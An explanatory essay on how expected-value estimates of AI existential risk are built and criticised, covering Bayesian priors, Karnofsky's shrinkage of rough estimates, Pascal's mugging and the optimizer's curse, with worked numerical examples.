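# Skeptical priors and Pascalian objections to expected-value estimates of AI risk

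## What an expected-value case for reducing AI risk consists of

Some AI researchers, philosophers and heads of AI companies believe that future AI systems could kill everyone, or leave humanity permanently unable to direct its own affairs. Others think this very unlikely. Past cases can't settle the question, so people who want more money and effort to go into prevention usually argue from expected value. They multiply the chance of a disaster by how bad it would be, and estimate how much a given piece of work would reduce the result. For example, the mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by AI by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, which is a thousandth of the world's population.

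Some critics of this kind of argument distrust the numbers that go into it. Others would distrust the conclusion even if the numbers were perfect, because they do not think a tiny chance of an enormous payoff should decide what anyone does. Understanding either criticism takes some probability and decision theory, most of which can be illustrated by the decision whether to carry an umbrella.

### Expected value and Bayes's rule

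The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability given that the act is done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Her credence in rain, meaning her degree of belief stated as a probability, is 60%. If she takes the umbrella, she stays dry but has to carry it, which she scores at 5 whatever the weather. If she leaves it at home, she scores the outcome at 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't. Taking the umbrella has an expected value of 5 and leaving it has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it.

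The scores have to show how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is preferred. If the scores were 4, 2 and 8 instead of 5, 0 and 10, the walker would still like being dry and unburdened best and being wet least, but leaving the umbrella would now have the higher expected value, 4.4 against 4. The size of the differences between outcomes can decide the choice, and in the AI case it very often does.

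Now let the walker, with her original scores, look out of the window and see a clear sky. Suppose that one rainy day in five starts clear, and three dry days in five. Out of a hundred days like this one, 60 bring rain, and 12 of those start clear. The other 40 stay dry, and 24 of those start clear. That makes 36 clear mornings, of which 12 end in rain, so her credence in rain should drop to one third. The 60% was her prior, the probability she held before taking the evidence into account. The third is her posterior, the probability she holds afterwards. Bayes's rule states the same step in general form:

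P(rain, given clear sky) = P(clear sky, given rain) × P(rain) / P(clear sky) = 0.2 × 0.6 / 0.36 = 1/3

At one chance in three, leaving the umbrella is worth about 6.7 against 5, and she goes without it.

Bayes's rule turns a prior into a posterior but does not supply the prior, and philosophers disagree about what should. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, subjective Bayesians permit any prior that obeys the laws of probability, while objective Bayesians also want it to be free from bias, which for many of them means spreading credence evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason not to. A walker estimating the chance of rain can mostly ignore this disagreement because she can count wet days. For an event that has never happened, the posterior may depend mostly on the choice of prior.

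### The four inputs

The AI argument compares two acts, funding some programme of work and not funding it. Call the probability of catastrophe without the programme p. If the programme removes a share f of that risk, the probability with it is p × (1 − f). Let V be the value that a catastrophe would destroy. Subtract the expected value of not funding from that of funding and, before costs, p × f × V is left. Divide by the cost C:

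expected good per dollar = p × f × V / C

The product p × f is the difference-making probability, the chance that this programme changes whether the catastrophe happens. It is always smaller than p, and usually far smaller. Gowers's 0.1% must be p × f, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points in the total risk, because otherwise his figure of eight million does not follow. If he had meant a thousandth of the existing risk, and that risk were 10%, the answer would have been about 800,000. Writers on the subject use "reduce the risk by 0.1%" in both senses.

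Economists rearrange the formula to ask how much a society should spend. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), Charles Jones of Stanford multiplies three deliberately low figures. He assumes 1% more spending would cut the risk by 0.01% of its size, which gives an effectiveness of 0.01. He puts the risk at 1% over two decades. For the value of a life, he divides $10 million, the figure American agencies use when they set safety rules, by yearly consumption of $56,000 per person, which gives about 180. The product, 0.01 × 1% × 180, is 1.8%, and he concludes that spending at least 1.8% of GDP is probably worthwhile.

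The evidence behind the inputs is very uneven. Cost is the easiest to estimate because budgets and salaries are on record, but an advocate needs to know what the next dollar buys rather than what the average dollar has bought so far. People often assume for simplicity that twice the money does twice the good, which makes the two figures the same.

The share of risk removed is the input with the weakest support. Experimenters can measure whether a training method makes present-day AI systems misbehave less often, but no experiment converts that into a share of the chance of catastrophe. Estimates of that share have to rely on judgement or on analogy with nuclear or aviation safety. To test how much his results depend on his assumptions, Jones varies the portion of the risk that money could ever eliminate from none to all, and the portion of that which a full year's GDP would remove from 0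 to 99%. Ranges this wide suggest that nobody has data to narrow them. Gowers gives the 0.1% only as a hypothetical, in a sentence that begins with "if".

### The probability, and what it is a probability of

There is more material for estimating p, including surveys of researchers, panels of forecasters, step-by-step arguments and the behaviour of current systems. None of it is an observed frequency like a count of wet days. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating p, and that each estimate reflects one person's views on how fast AI will develop, how hard it is to control and how well governments will cope.

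A reader has to know which event a published figure describes before judging whether the figure is any good. An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, which can happen even if people survive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes extinction, which removes living humanity, from a permanent loss of agency, which removes the capacities people need to shape their future. In the forecasting studies that come up most often, a global catastrophe is an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. That would be some 800 million deaths, more than in any war in history, but humanity might still recover. P(doom) is an informal name for a person's credence that AI will cause extinction or a comparable disaster, and people differ on what counts as comparable. In *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*, a discussion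 on the forum LessWrong, one participant points out that a permanent loss of power over the future is an existential catastrophe by the standard definition, even in versions that many people would not call doom.

People often quote figures for one of these as figures for another. In 2023 TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* reported a 50% chance of doom, attributing the figure to Paul Christiano, a researcher who had worked on making OpenAI's language models safe. On the podcast the figure came from, Christiano had also put the chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die at 10–20%. In a written breakdown that spring, he gave a 46% chance that humanity would have irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, a 22% chance of an AI takeover, and a 20% chance that most humans would die within those ten years, from any cause.

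More careful documents also group together evidence about what may be different events. In two consecutive paragraphs, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic" (Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field), a survey question about outcomes that are "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", and a 10–25% chance of something going badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization" (Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic). The threshold for "catastrophic" can also be much lower. The University of Queensland (2026) reported that experts considered 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic if nobody acts within five years. "Catastrophic" there meant over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights.

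An estimate of AI risk can depend more on the level of harm being forecast than on which expert gives it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave a 5% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by then, even assuming AI advances rapidly.

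Because the estimate multiplies p by V, both must describe the same event. Someone who takes a probability from a study of global catastrophes and multiplies it by the value of humanity's entire future counts even the catastrophes people would recover from as the loss of that whole future.

### How many lives are at stake

Estimates of V vary the most. The narrowest count includes only people now alive, so it requires a census and a judgment about what a life is worth. Many advocates also count everyone who would live later if the catastrophe did not happen. The best-known figures come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living about a century, there is room for 10¹⁶ more lives. If humanity also settles other star systems and runs human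 minds as computer programs, Bostrom's figure rises to 10⁵².

He used the smaller number, 10¹⁶ lives, to calculate the expected gain from lowering the risk by one millionth of one percentage point, which is a probability of 10⁻⁸. The gain is 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸, or a hundred million lives.

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, philosophers who defend giving the far future priority in today's decisions, arrive at large numbers more cautiously. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper starts from a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years, at ten billion lives a century. That chance alone gives 10¹⁴ expected lives. In an example quoted in the critical essay *Against Longtermism*, they suppose that $1 billion of grants would cut the probability of an AI catastrophe by 0.001%, with 10¹⁵ lives to come. On those assumptions, a donor who gives $10,000 does as much expected good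 as someone who saves 100,000 lives.

To see how V affects the answer, suppose a programme costs $1 billion and removes one thousandth of a 5% risk of extinction. The difference-making probability is then 1 in 20,000.

| Lives at stake | Expected lives saved | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|
| 8.2 billion (people alive now) | 410,000 | about $2,400 |
| 10¹⁴ (Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figure) | 5 billion | 20 cents |
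| 10¹⁶ (Bostrom, Earth only) | 500 billion | a fifth of a cent |
| 10⁵² (Bostrom, with space settlement and digital minds) | 5 × 10⁴⁷ | effectively nothing |

If the programme were a million times less effective, it would have one chance in 20 billion of making a difference. Counting only people alive today, its billion dollars would save less than half a life in expectation, too little to justify funding it. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, it would still save 500,000 in expectation, at $2,000 each, which is less per life than the original programme in the first row. Once V is that large, almost any p and f above zero will seem to justify the spending.

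Astronomers can roughly estimate how long the Earth will stay habitable, but nobody can check a forecast of whether the survivors would last that long. Whether the sum should include people who may never exist is a question for moral philosophy.

### Two separate objections

One objection to such a calculation, which we can call the reliability objection, is that its inputs are unreliable. Errors in a product multiply, so if p, f and V could each be ten times too high, the answer could be a thousand times too high. People who raise this objection can still use expected value to choose, but they want the estimate corrected before anyone acts on it. The charity evaluator GiveWell argued in 2011 that the right correction pulls a rough estimate back toward a skeptical prior.

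The Pascalian objection is that a decision rule should not let very small probabilities dictate a choice, even if those probabilities are accurate. It is named after Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger promises a reward so vast that even a tiny chance he is honest seems to oblige the victim to hand over his wallet. People who press this objection propose changing the rule, for instance by ignoring chances below some threshold or by capping how much any outcome can count. Decision theorists also separate this problem from doubts about the probabilities themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2022 entry "Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility" lists imprecise probabilities and unbounded value as distinct challenges to the standard theory.

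If an infallible source confirmed that the weakened programme above had one chance in 20 billion of saving 10¹⁶ lives, the reliability objection would no longer apply. A donor could still refuse to spend a billion dollars on it because it would almost certainly achieve nothing, while the same money would almost certainly save people from malaria.

An advocate might put the risk at 10% and believe a large international effort would remove a tenth of it, which gives a 1% chance of preventing the catastrophe. People insure their houses against smaller chances than that. Issawiki's *Pascal's mugging and AI safety* sets out the usual reply to the Pascalian charge, which is that ordinary expected-value reasoning works well enough at 1%, and that AI safety work's chance of success is closer to 1% than to the mugger's astronomically small odds. But the advocate got the 1% by multiplying two guesses.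 If the true figure is a hundred or a million times lower, the reply fails, and it gives a critic who doubts the estimate's reliability no reason to rule that out.

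## How a rough estimate is adjusted toward a prior

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky treats a rough estimate of a project's good as an imperfect measurement and combines it with a prior for how much good similar projects usually do. This adjustment, which statisticians call shrinkage, gives a result between the estimate and the prior. The less reliable the estimate, the closer the result is to the prior.

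### Explicit expected value

Karnofsky opposes a practice he calls "explicit expected value". People who follow it multiply rough guesses together and admit that the product could be far off, but argue that they can use it as the expected value because it is as likely to be too low as too high. They then rank their options by these figures, giving a guess as much weight as a well-tested result.

One of Karnofsky's examples comes from a 2010 exchange with Will Crouch (who now publishes as William MacAskill) of Giving What We Can, a group that recommends charities. Crouch was defending a charity that helps governments treat people for parasitic worms. He took a published estimate that deworming buys a year of healthy life for $3.40, assumed that the charity wasted 26% of its money, and arrived at $4.60, which was still better than the published figures for bed nets. He adjusted for waste at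 the charity but not for the chance that the $3.40 estimate was wrong. A few months after his 2011 post, Karnofsky wrote in GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* that GiveWell had found major problems in one of the most prominent sources of such estimates.

Karnofsky had also met many people who thought charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best ones to support. They argued that with stakes so high, "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough.

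Karnofsky thought that taking rough estimates literally failed a common-sense test. Suppose a man can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but he also makes a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. If he takes the guess literally, he should let the child drown. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where GiveWell's post also appeared, replied that a wild guess deserves a probability below one half, which would make saving the child the better choice. But assigning that probability already lowers the estimate because it is a guess, which is what Karnofsky wanted people to do.

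### Restaurants and beers

Karnofsky's simplest example is a choice between two restaurants on Yelp. A new one has three reviews averaging 5 stars, and an older one has 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one more, since any restaurant can please three customers.

BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, has a formula for this problem:

weighted rank = v/(v + m) × R + m/(v + m) × C

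R is the beer's average score and v is its number of reviews. C is the average across the whole list and m is a number the site chooses. When Karnofsky wrote, C was 3.66 and m was 10, so the formula in effect gave every beer ten extra reviews at the average score. A beer with one five-star review scores 3.78, a beer with ten scores 4.33, and a beer with a hundred scores 4.88. With the same settings, the new restaurant would drop to 3.97 and the old one to 4.70.

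The choice of m makes a large difference. Karnofsky believed that BeerAdvocate had once used a higher number, and that when the site lowered it, lesser-known beers overtook the mainstream ones at the top of the list. He could not see what would justify 10 over 1 or 100. In principle, m should be the variance among reviews of the same beer divided by the variance in true quality between beers. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. If reviews of one beer have a standard deviation of 0.9 stars and true quality between beers has a standard deviation of 0.3, m should be 9.

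A review site has the data to estimate both numbers, but donors don't. Karnofsky pointed out that donors also can't be sure which average to use. They could compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, all health charities, or everything people do to help others. Each of these reference classes would give a different prior.

### Weighting by reliability

A cost-effectiveness estimate doesn't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky needed another measure of reliability. He asked Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, to work out the mathematics for a prior and an estimate error that both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Let the prior have mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and let the estimate x have an error with standard deviation σ. Bayes's rule then gives

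adjusted value = (μ₀/σ₀² + x/σ²) / (1/σ₀² + 1/σ²)

The adjusted estimate is an average of the prior mean and the rough estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. Doubling the rough estimate's standard error cuts its weight to a quarter. BeerAdvocate's formula is a special case, because averaging v independent reviews divides the variance by v.

In Karnofsky's illustrations, the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and someone estimates that an action is worth 10. If the estimate's error is 0.5, the adjusted value is 8. An error of 1 gives 5, an error of 3 gives 1, and an error of 10 gives about 0.1. In the last case, zero lies within one standard deviation of the estimate, and Karnofsky concluded that such an estimate should have practically no effect on anyone's view.

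The formula also shows why he puts more trust in conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support. If a hundred independent estimates of 10 each have an error of 10, their average has an error of only 1, and the adjusted value rises from 0.1 for a single estimate to 5 for the average. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a 2013 reply on LessWrong, adds that repeated evidence about one step of an argument is of limited help while the other steps stay uncertain. For example, the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe could be wrong by a factor of ten, and the estimated share of it that a programme removes by a factor of a hundred. Even if the probability were known exactly, the product of the two could still be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

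*Error-Adjusted Expected Value* (2011), a post on a philosophy blog, endorsed adjusting rough estimates toward a prior. It took the idea as support for a long-held suspicion that a guessed probability of some future technology destroying the world should not count the same as an equal, well-established probability of an asteroid strike. A commenter suggested representing the guess as a wide range of probabilities instead of a single number.

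The adjustment can also be too large. The formula treats the estimate as a raw measurement, but people who produce estimates usually have priors of their own and may already have lowered anything that looked too good. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* warns that applying the formula to such an estimate counts the prior twice. For example, an analyst with a raw figure of 10 and an error of 1 might correctly report 5, and a reader who mistook the 5 for a raw figure with the same error would cut it to 2.5.

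### The mugger's claim

Karnofsky then applied the formula to Pascal's mugging. In his version the stranger threatens a vast harm instead of promising a vast reward. The prior again has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so one unit is the typical spread in how much good a person's actions do. Someone estimates that giving in is worth X units, but so roughly that the right figure could easily be 0 or 2X. Karnofsky represents this as an error with standard deviation X. With x = X and σ = X, the formula becomes

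adjusted value = (0 + X/X²) / (1 + 1/X²) = X/(X² + 1)

For large X, the adjusted estimate is just under 1/X. The claim grows in proportion to X, but its weight shrinks with the square of X, so the adjusted estimate falls as X increases beyond 1.

| Claimed value X | Adjusted value | X after a flat 99.99% discount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 100 |

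This agreed with Karnofsky's intuition that a threat to harm one person deserves more attention than a threat to harm a hundred, because the larger threat is less plausible.

The last column applies a flat discount, a habit Karnofsky criticized. People who sense that their estimates are too optimistic often multiply them by a round figure such as 1% or 10%. Others argue that even if their analysis is 99.99% likely to be wrong, the remaining 0.01% is enough to justify acting. Karnofsky objected that nobody had checked whether the size of the discount fit how weak the estimate was, how strong the prior was and how far apart the two were. In his model, the flat discount matches the proper adjustment only for a claim of about 100. It is too large for smaller claims and too small for larger ones, and for a claim of a million the discounted value is still a hundred million times too high.

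He also rejected the idea that someone with only a vague prior can take a rough estimate more or less literally. He argued that everyone has seen what some of their own actions achieved, which gives them evidence for a prior. Even a wide prior matters when the estimate's error is wider. If the prior's standard deviation were 10 instead of 1, a claim of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 would still shrink to 0.1. To take that claim nearly at face value, a person would need a prior much wider than 1,000 units, which means expecting actions to routinely do that much good or harm.

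### Why larger claims are worth less in this model

The result depends partly on the error growing with the claim. If the error stayed at 10, the adjusted value would be X/101, and the mugger could make it as large as he liked by promising more. The adjusted value falls as X grows only if the error grows faster than the square root of X. That is a fair assumption for a product of guesses, because an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of two has an error a thousand times larger when the figure is a thousand times larger.

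The adjustment also depends on the shape of the prior. Suppose careful researchers estimate a project's value at 1,000 with an error of only 100. Taken alone, their work would make any value below 700 very unlikely. The formula still reduces the estimate to 0.1, because a normal distribution has thin tails, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls extremely fast. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* calculates that ten standard deviations from the centre, the density is already about 10⁻²² of its value at the centre. At a thousand standard deviations, no realistic evidence could outweigh the prior.

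Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, objected to Karnofsky's illustration in which the estimate is 10 and its error is 1. The curves for the prior and the estimate barely overlap, and he thought that anyone who saw this should admit confusion instead of settling on a compromise of 5. If the prior and the error were both right, an estimate that high would turn up about once in a trillion tries, so it is far more likely that one of them is wrong. Another commenter thought the chart was an artificial example meant to make the effect visible. Yudkowsky's objection does not apply to the mugging calculation, because the error there is as large as the claim, which makes a high estimate unsurprising.

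Carl Shulman compared the normal prior with what charities have achieved. Vaccination in poor countries appears to save hundreds of times as many lives per dollar as typical lifesaving spending in rich countries. Under a normal distribution, only a few samples in a hundred thousand fall more than four standard deviations above the mean, and about one in a trillion falls more than seven above it. Someone who held this prior would have to dismiss the apparent benefits of vaccination, too, as an error or a hoax.

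Shulman also argued that the normal prior leads to an absurd conclusion. If humanity has a decent chance of a long future, then some efforts to protect it, such as tracking asteroids, must have been immensely cost-effective. The prior makes immensely cost-effective charities almost impossible, so it implies that humanity is doomed. He thought this problem remained even with a log-normal prior, which is less extreme.

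Another objection was that a normal prior centred on zero makes great harm as likely as great good. One LessWrong commenter argued that this symmetry was the main reason the prior lowered estimates so much. He pointed out that an asteroid-defence programme will probably either do nothing or save the world, and is much less likely to kill billions of people than to save them. Others replied that the prior lowered estimates because it made very good outcomes so improbable.

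They were mostly right. If we remove the negative half of the prior, so that no action can do harm, the adjusted value no longer falls to zero. It still never rises above about 0.9, whatever the mugger promises, and for very large claims it settles near 0.8, the average of the new prior. The value of a huge claim approaches zero under the original prior because that prior is symmetric, but it stays small even without the symmetry because the prior has a thin tail.

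### The same claim with a log-normal prior

The errors in a product like p × f × V multiply, so they are easier to handle on a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition. A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm follows a bell curve. Karnofsky wrote that the analysis could be extended to the log-normal case by applying it to the logarithms, but he did not work through it. The formula carries over, but the main result about mugging changes.

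Take a prior with a median of 1 and a spread of one order of magnitude, so that about two thirds of projects are worth between 0.1 and 10. Someone claims that a project is worth 1,000,000, using a method with an error of two orders of magnitude. In base-10 logarithms the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the estimate is 6, and its error is 2. The inverse variances are 1 and 1/4, so the estimate gets a fifth of the weight:

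adjusted logarithm = 0.2 × 6 = 1.2

adjusted median = 10^1.2 ≈ 16

The expected value is higher than the median, because the project could turn out to be worth far more than 16 but cannot be worth less than nothing. The variance of the adjusted logarithm is 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8, and the standard formula for the mean of a log-normal quantity gives

adjusted mean = 10^(1.2 + 0.8 × ln(10)/2) ≈ 130

| Claimed value | Adjusted median | Adjusted mean |
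|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 33 |
| 1,000,000 | 16 | 130 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 63 | 530 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 250 | 2,100 |

This is still a severe correction. The prior's mean is about 14, so a project claimed to do a million times as much good as the typical one ends up about nine times as good as the average. But the adjusted value keeps rising with the claim, roughly fourfold for every thousandfold increase. Replacing Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives with his 10⁵² would make the claim 10³⁶ times larger and the adjusted value about 16 million times larger.

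With this prior, the flat 99.99% discount is about right for a claim of a million, which it reduces to 100, close to the adjusted mean of 130. The discount is much too small for a claim of a trillion.

Karnofsky's result holds again if the error, in orders of magnitude, grows in proportion to the number of zeros in the claim. A claim of a million with an error of six orders of magnitude has an adjusted median of about 1.4. For a claim of a trillion with an error of twelve orders, the median is about 1.2. This assumption fits a mugger's claims, because a mugger can add zeros freely and without evidence. It fits an estimate of the Earth's habitable lifetime much less well, because astronomers' errors do not grow by an order of magnitude with every zero in their answer.

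Guy Srinivasan, commenting on the GiveWell blog, found a mistake in the log-normal part of Amodei's write-up that affects what "unbiased" means. Amodei had given the logarithm of the error a mean of 0 and the error itself a mean of 1, which cannot both be true. The reply was that he must have meant a median of 1, which is the assumption behind the table above. If the error factor instead has a mean of 1 and a spread of two orders of magnitude, its median is about 1 in 40,000. Most estimates would then be far too low, and a claim of a million would have an adjusted mean of about 1,100. Few people would say that charities usually underestimate their own work by that much. Srinivasan recalculated with a mean of 1 and found that a large error still made large adjusted values hard to reach.

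### Heavier tails

*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* illustrates shrinkage with a charity that hopes to invent a "metawidget". Its work has just under a 50% chance of being worth 0, a 50% chance of being worth 1, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of being worth 100. An analyst reports that the value is 100. Her method finds the right answer half the time and otherwise picks one of the three values at random, so she is four times as likely to report 100 when it is the true value as when it is not. Her report raises the expected value only from 0.51 to 0.54.

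Now suppose that the best outcome is worth 1,000,000 instead of 100 but just as probable. The same report from the same analyst would bring the expected value to about 400. Her reliability hasn't changed, so shrinkage kept the expected value low in the first case only because the best outcome was improbable enough relative to its value.

Karnofsky thought the crucial question about any prior was whether the probability of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. He expected his broad conclusions to hold for any reasonable prior that meets this condition, including most power laws, and thought that a prior that does not would have "major strange and problematic implications".

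In a power law, the probability of exceeding X is proportional to 1/X^α for some constant α. The 2013 reply tries α = 1.5 for the number of lives a charity saves per million dollars, with a minimum of 10. One charity in 1,000 then saves at least 1,000 lives, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. The second figure is a hundred times larger but a thousand times rarer, so this prior passes Karnofsky's test, though only narrowly. Evidence that favoured the larger claim by a further factor of ten would make the two equal in expected value. The reply argues that evidence often overcomes much longer odds. The prior odds against running into a friend in a foreign country may be billions to one, but a good look at the friend's face is enough to overcome them.

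If the prior follows a power law and the error multiplies the true value by some factor, the proportional discount stops growing once claims are large. With α = 1.5 and an error of one order of magnitude, the adjusted mean of any large claim is about 1/200 of the claim, so making the claim a thousand times larger also makes the adjusted mean a thousand times larger.

If α is 1 or less, the prior fails the test, and its expected value is infinite before any evidence. One commenter pointed out that a heavy-tailed prior can matter even to someone who doesn't believe in it. He put the chance that such a prior was a better approximation at 1 in 10,000 or more, which he thought was enough to bring back the mugging problem. A small credence in heavy tails can dominate the calculation, just as the small chance that the mugger is honest can.

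### The dispute under the post

Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-founded Giving What We Can, accepted the general idea of adjusting estimates toward a prior. He wrote that someone who scores 150 on one IQ test should expect to score lower on the next, and that his group already adjusted its estimates toward the average informally. But he thought neither a normal nor a log-normal prior was correct for Pascal's mugging. Even for health programmes in poor countries, he considered the log-normal only a useful approximation, because some programmes do harm and others save so much money that their cost-effectiveness is close to infinite.

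Karnofsky doubted that he and Ord agreed as much as Ord thought. Giving What We Can had published claims that some charities were about 100 times as effective as typical health programmes in poor countries, and Karnofsky knew of no analysis in which the group examined how wrong the underlying estimates might be. Ord answered that the group quoted raw figures because it had no others, and that it often told people the figures were rough.

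David Barry, another commenter, tested how much the choice of prior mattered. He started from a published estimate of $100 per life saved for charities treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, and assumed that it described a charity in the top 5%. If the cost-effectiveness of the middle 95% of such charities spans four orders of magnitude, as he read GiveWell's view, the typical one saves a life for about $4,500. If it spans only one, as he thought Giving What We Can believed, the figure is $260. Barry later noticed that he had not adjusted the $100 estimate itself. His calculation still shows that two people can start from the same published figure and disagree by a factor of 17 about the typical charity, purely because they disagree about how much charities differ.

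Several readers objected that Karnofsky seemed to attack the principle of choosing the option with the highest expected value, when his argument only showed that people were calculating expected values badly. Karnofsky agreed that he did not object to the principle. He described himself as risk-neutral in his giving, meaning that he would choose a gamble on saving lives over a safer option if the gamble had a higher expected value.

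Amodei thought these readers were too quick to treat the matter as technical. He wrote that writing down probabilities and payoffs is usually a poor way to maximize expected value, though that may be the right goal, because the calculation is too hard to do well. He compared this approach to explaining the Second World War by simulating every elementary particle on Earth. He had meant his formula to show that literal estimates mislead, and did not expect donors to use it to make decisions. In the same exchange, he argued that most of the extreme technological threats people had proposed were too poorly understood and too far off for detailed models to help.

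Jonah Sinick replied to Karnofsky that charities probably vary in true value by many orders of magnitude, and that intuition is bad at noticing such differences. In 2013 another reader cited research by the psychologist Robyn Dawes in which simple formulas, even with crude weights, predicted outcomes better than experts did. Karnofsky accepted some of that evidence but did not think it applied, because expected-value calculations are often complicated and take guesses as inputs.

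He preferred to rely on a prior he could not write down. He believed that his mind drew on far more experience than he could list, and that a formal prior built only from what he could name and justify might be less accurate. He admitted that a gut feeling can be an excuse for believing what one likes. To guard against this, he stated his intuition openly and let other people argue with it. This is a weaker check than a formula, because critics can't examine the steps behind a feeling for mistakes as they can with a calculation.

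In a comment under GiveWell's LessWrong copy of the post, Karnofsky wrote that he was disputing only the argument that any imaginable chance of success is enough to justify work on existential risk. He did not claim to have ruled out such work. Some readers objected that a bell curve cannot describe a catastrophe that either happens or doesn't. He replied that his curves described errors in the estimated value of an action. Those errors can be very large when the probability of the catastrophe is a wild guess. He added that the adjustment should be smaller for a risk that people understand well, and he thought that work on asteroids might be a promising use of money.

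## Why the option with the highest estimate is usually overestimated

Karnofsky's formula adjusts one estimate at a time, but donors usually compare several options and fund whichever looks best. Choosing this way adds another error, even if nobody exaggerates. In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), James Smith and Robert Winkler of Duke University proved that a decision-maker whose estimates are right on average will still, on average, get less than she expected if she always picks the option with the highest estimate. The option she picks may well be good, but she has probably overrated it.

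Builders bidding for a contract have a similar problem, as a reader of the statistician Andrew Gelman's post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) pointed out. The winner is the lowest bidder, who has probably underestimated his costs.

Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) give a short proof. If A is the option with the highest estimate and B is the truly best option (they may be the same), then A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's. A's estimate therefore exceeds A's true value by at least as much as B's estimate exceeds B's. B's error averages zero, since nobody chose B for its estimate, so A's error averages zero or more. The proof works for any number of options and for error distributions of any shape.

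### Ten speculative programmes

Suppose a donor considers ten speculative programmes, each truly worth 100. Her estimates are right on average, but their errors have a standard deviation of 100. Smith and Winkler calculated that with ten equally good options and normally distributed errors, the highest estimate is on average 1.54 standard deviations too high. The donor's highest-rated programme will therefore appear to be worth about 254 on average.

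The donor might also have the option of a programme that is truly worth 150, which researchers have measured so well that its estimate is also 150. It is the best choice, but she will pass it over 97.5% of the time, because at least one speculative programme will have an estimate above 150. On average she gets about 101 instead of 150.

| Speculative programmes considered | Average highest estimate | How often it beats the programme worth 150 |
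|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 31% |
| 3 | 185 | 67% |
| 10 | 254 | 97.5% |
| 30 | about 300 | over 99.9% |

The figure for 30 programmes is based on a textbook passage quoted in Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011). The donor does worse the more programmes she looks at, even though the programmes themselves are no worse.

A commenter under Muehlhauser's post generated a similar case at random. One box holds 50 gold coins and is labelled accurately. Nine others hold 45 each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The nine labels were 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Five were above 50, so those boxes looked better than the one that was actually best, and the box labelled 60 held 15 fewer coins than labelled.

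The curse is weaker when the options differ in true value, because the best one is then more likely to have the highest estimate. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the decision-maker picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates her choice by 0.54 standard deviations on average. The original paper gave the average overestimate as 0.22, but Smith and Winkler published a correction in 2007 after learning of an error in their simulation. The corrected overestimates were substantially larger throughout.

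Shared errors weaken the curse too. Smith and Winkler gave the example of a research project with several possible strategies, whose estimates all depend on the same guess about whether the technology will work. If that guess is too high, every strategy is overestimated, but none gains an advantage over the others. Estimates for programmes to reduce AI risk also share errors, because they all multiply by the same probability of catastrophe, p, and the same number of lives, V. A donor who puts p ten times too high will still rank these programmes correctly. But the estimate for malaria nets does not include p, so when she compares AI work with nets, the whole error favours AI work.

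### When a correction changes the choice

Gelman writes that the optimizer in this story expects too much from its decisions but isn't making bad ones. That is true if every option has the same prior and the same size of error. Shrinkage then moves every estimate the same fraction of the way toward the same average, so their order doesn't change. Suppose the donor's prior for any programme has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 50. With an error of 100, each speculative estimate gets a weight of one fifth, so 254 becomes 131 and 200 becomes 120. She should still prefer the programme that scored 254. The correction matters only if she is deciding whether to spend the money at all.

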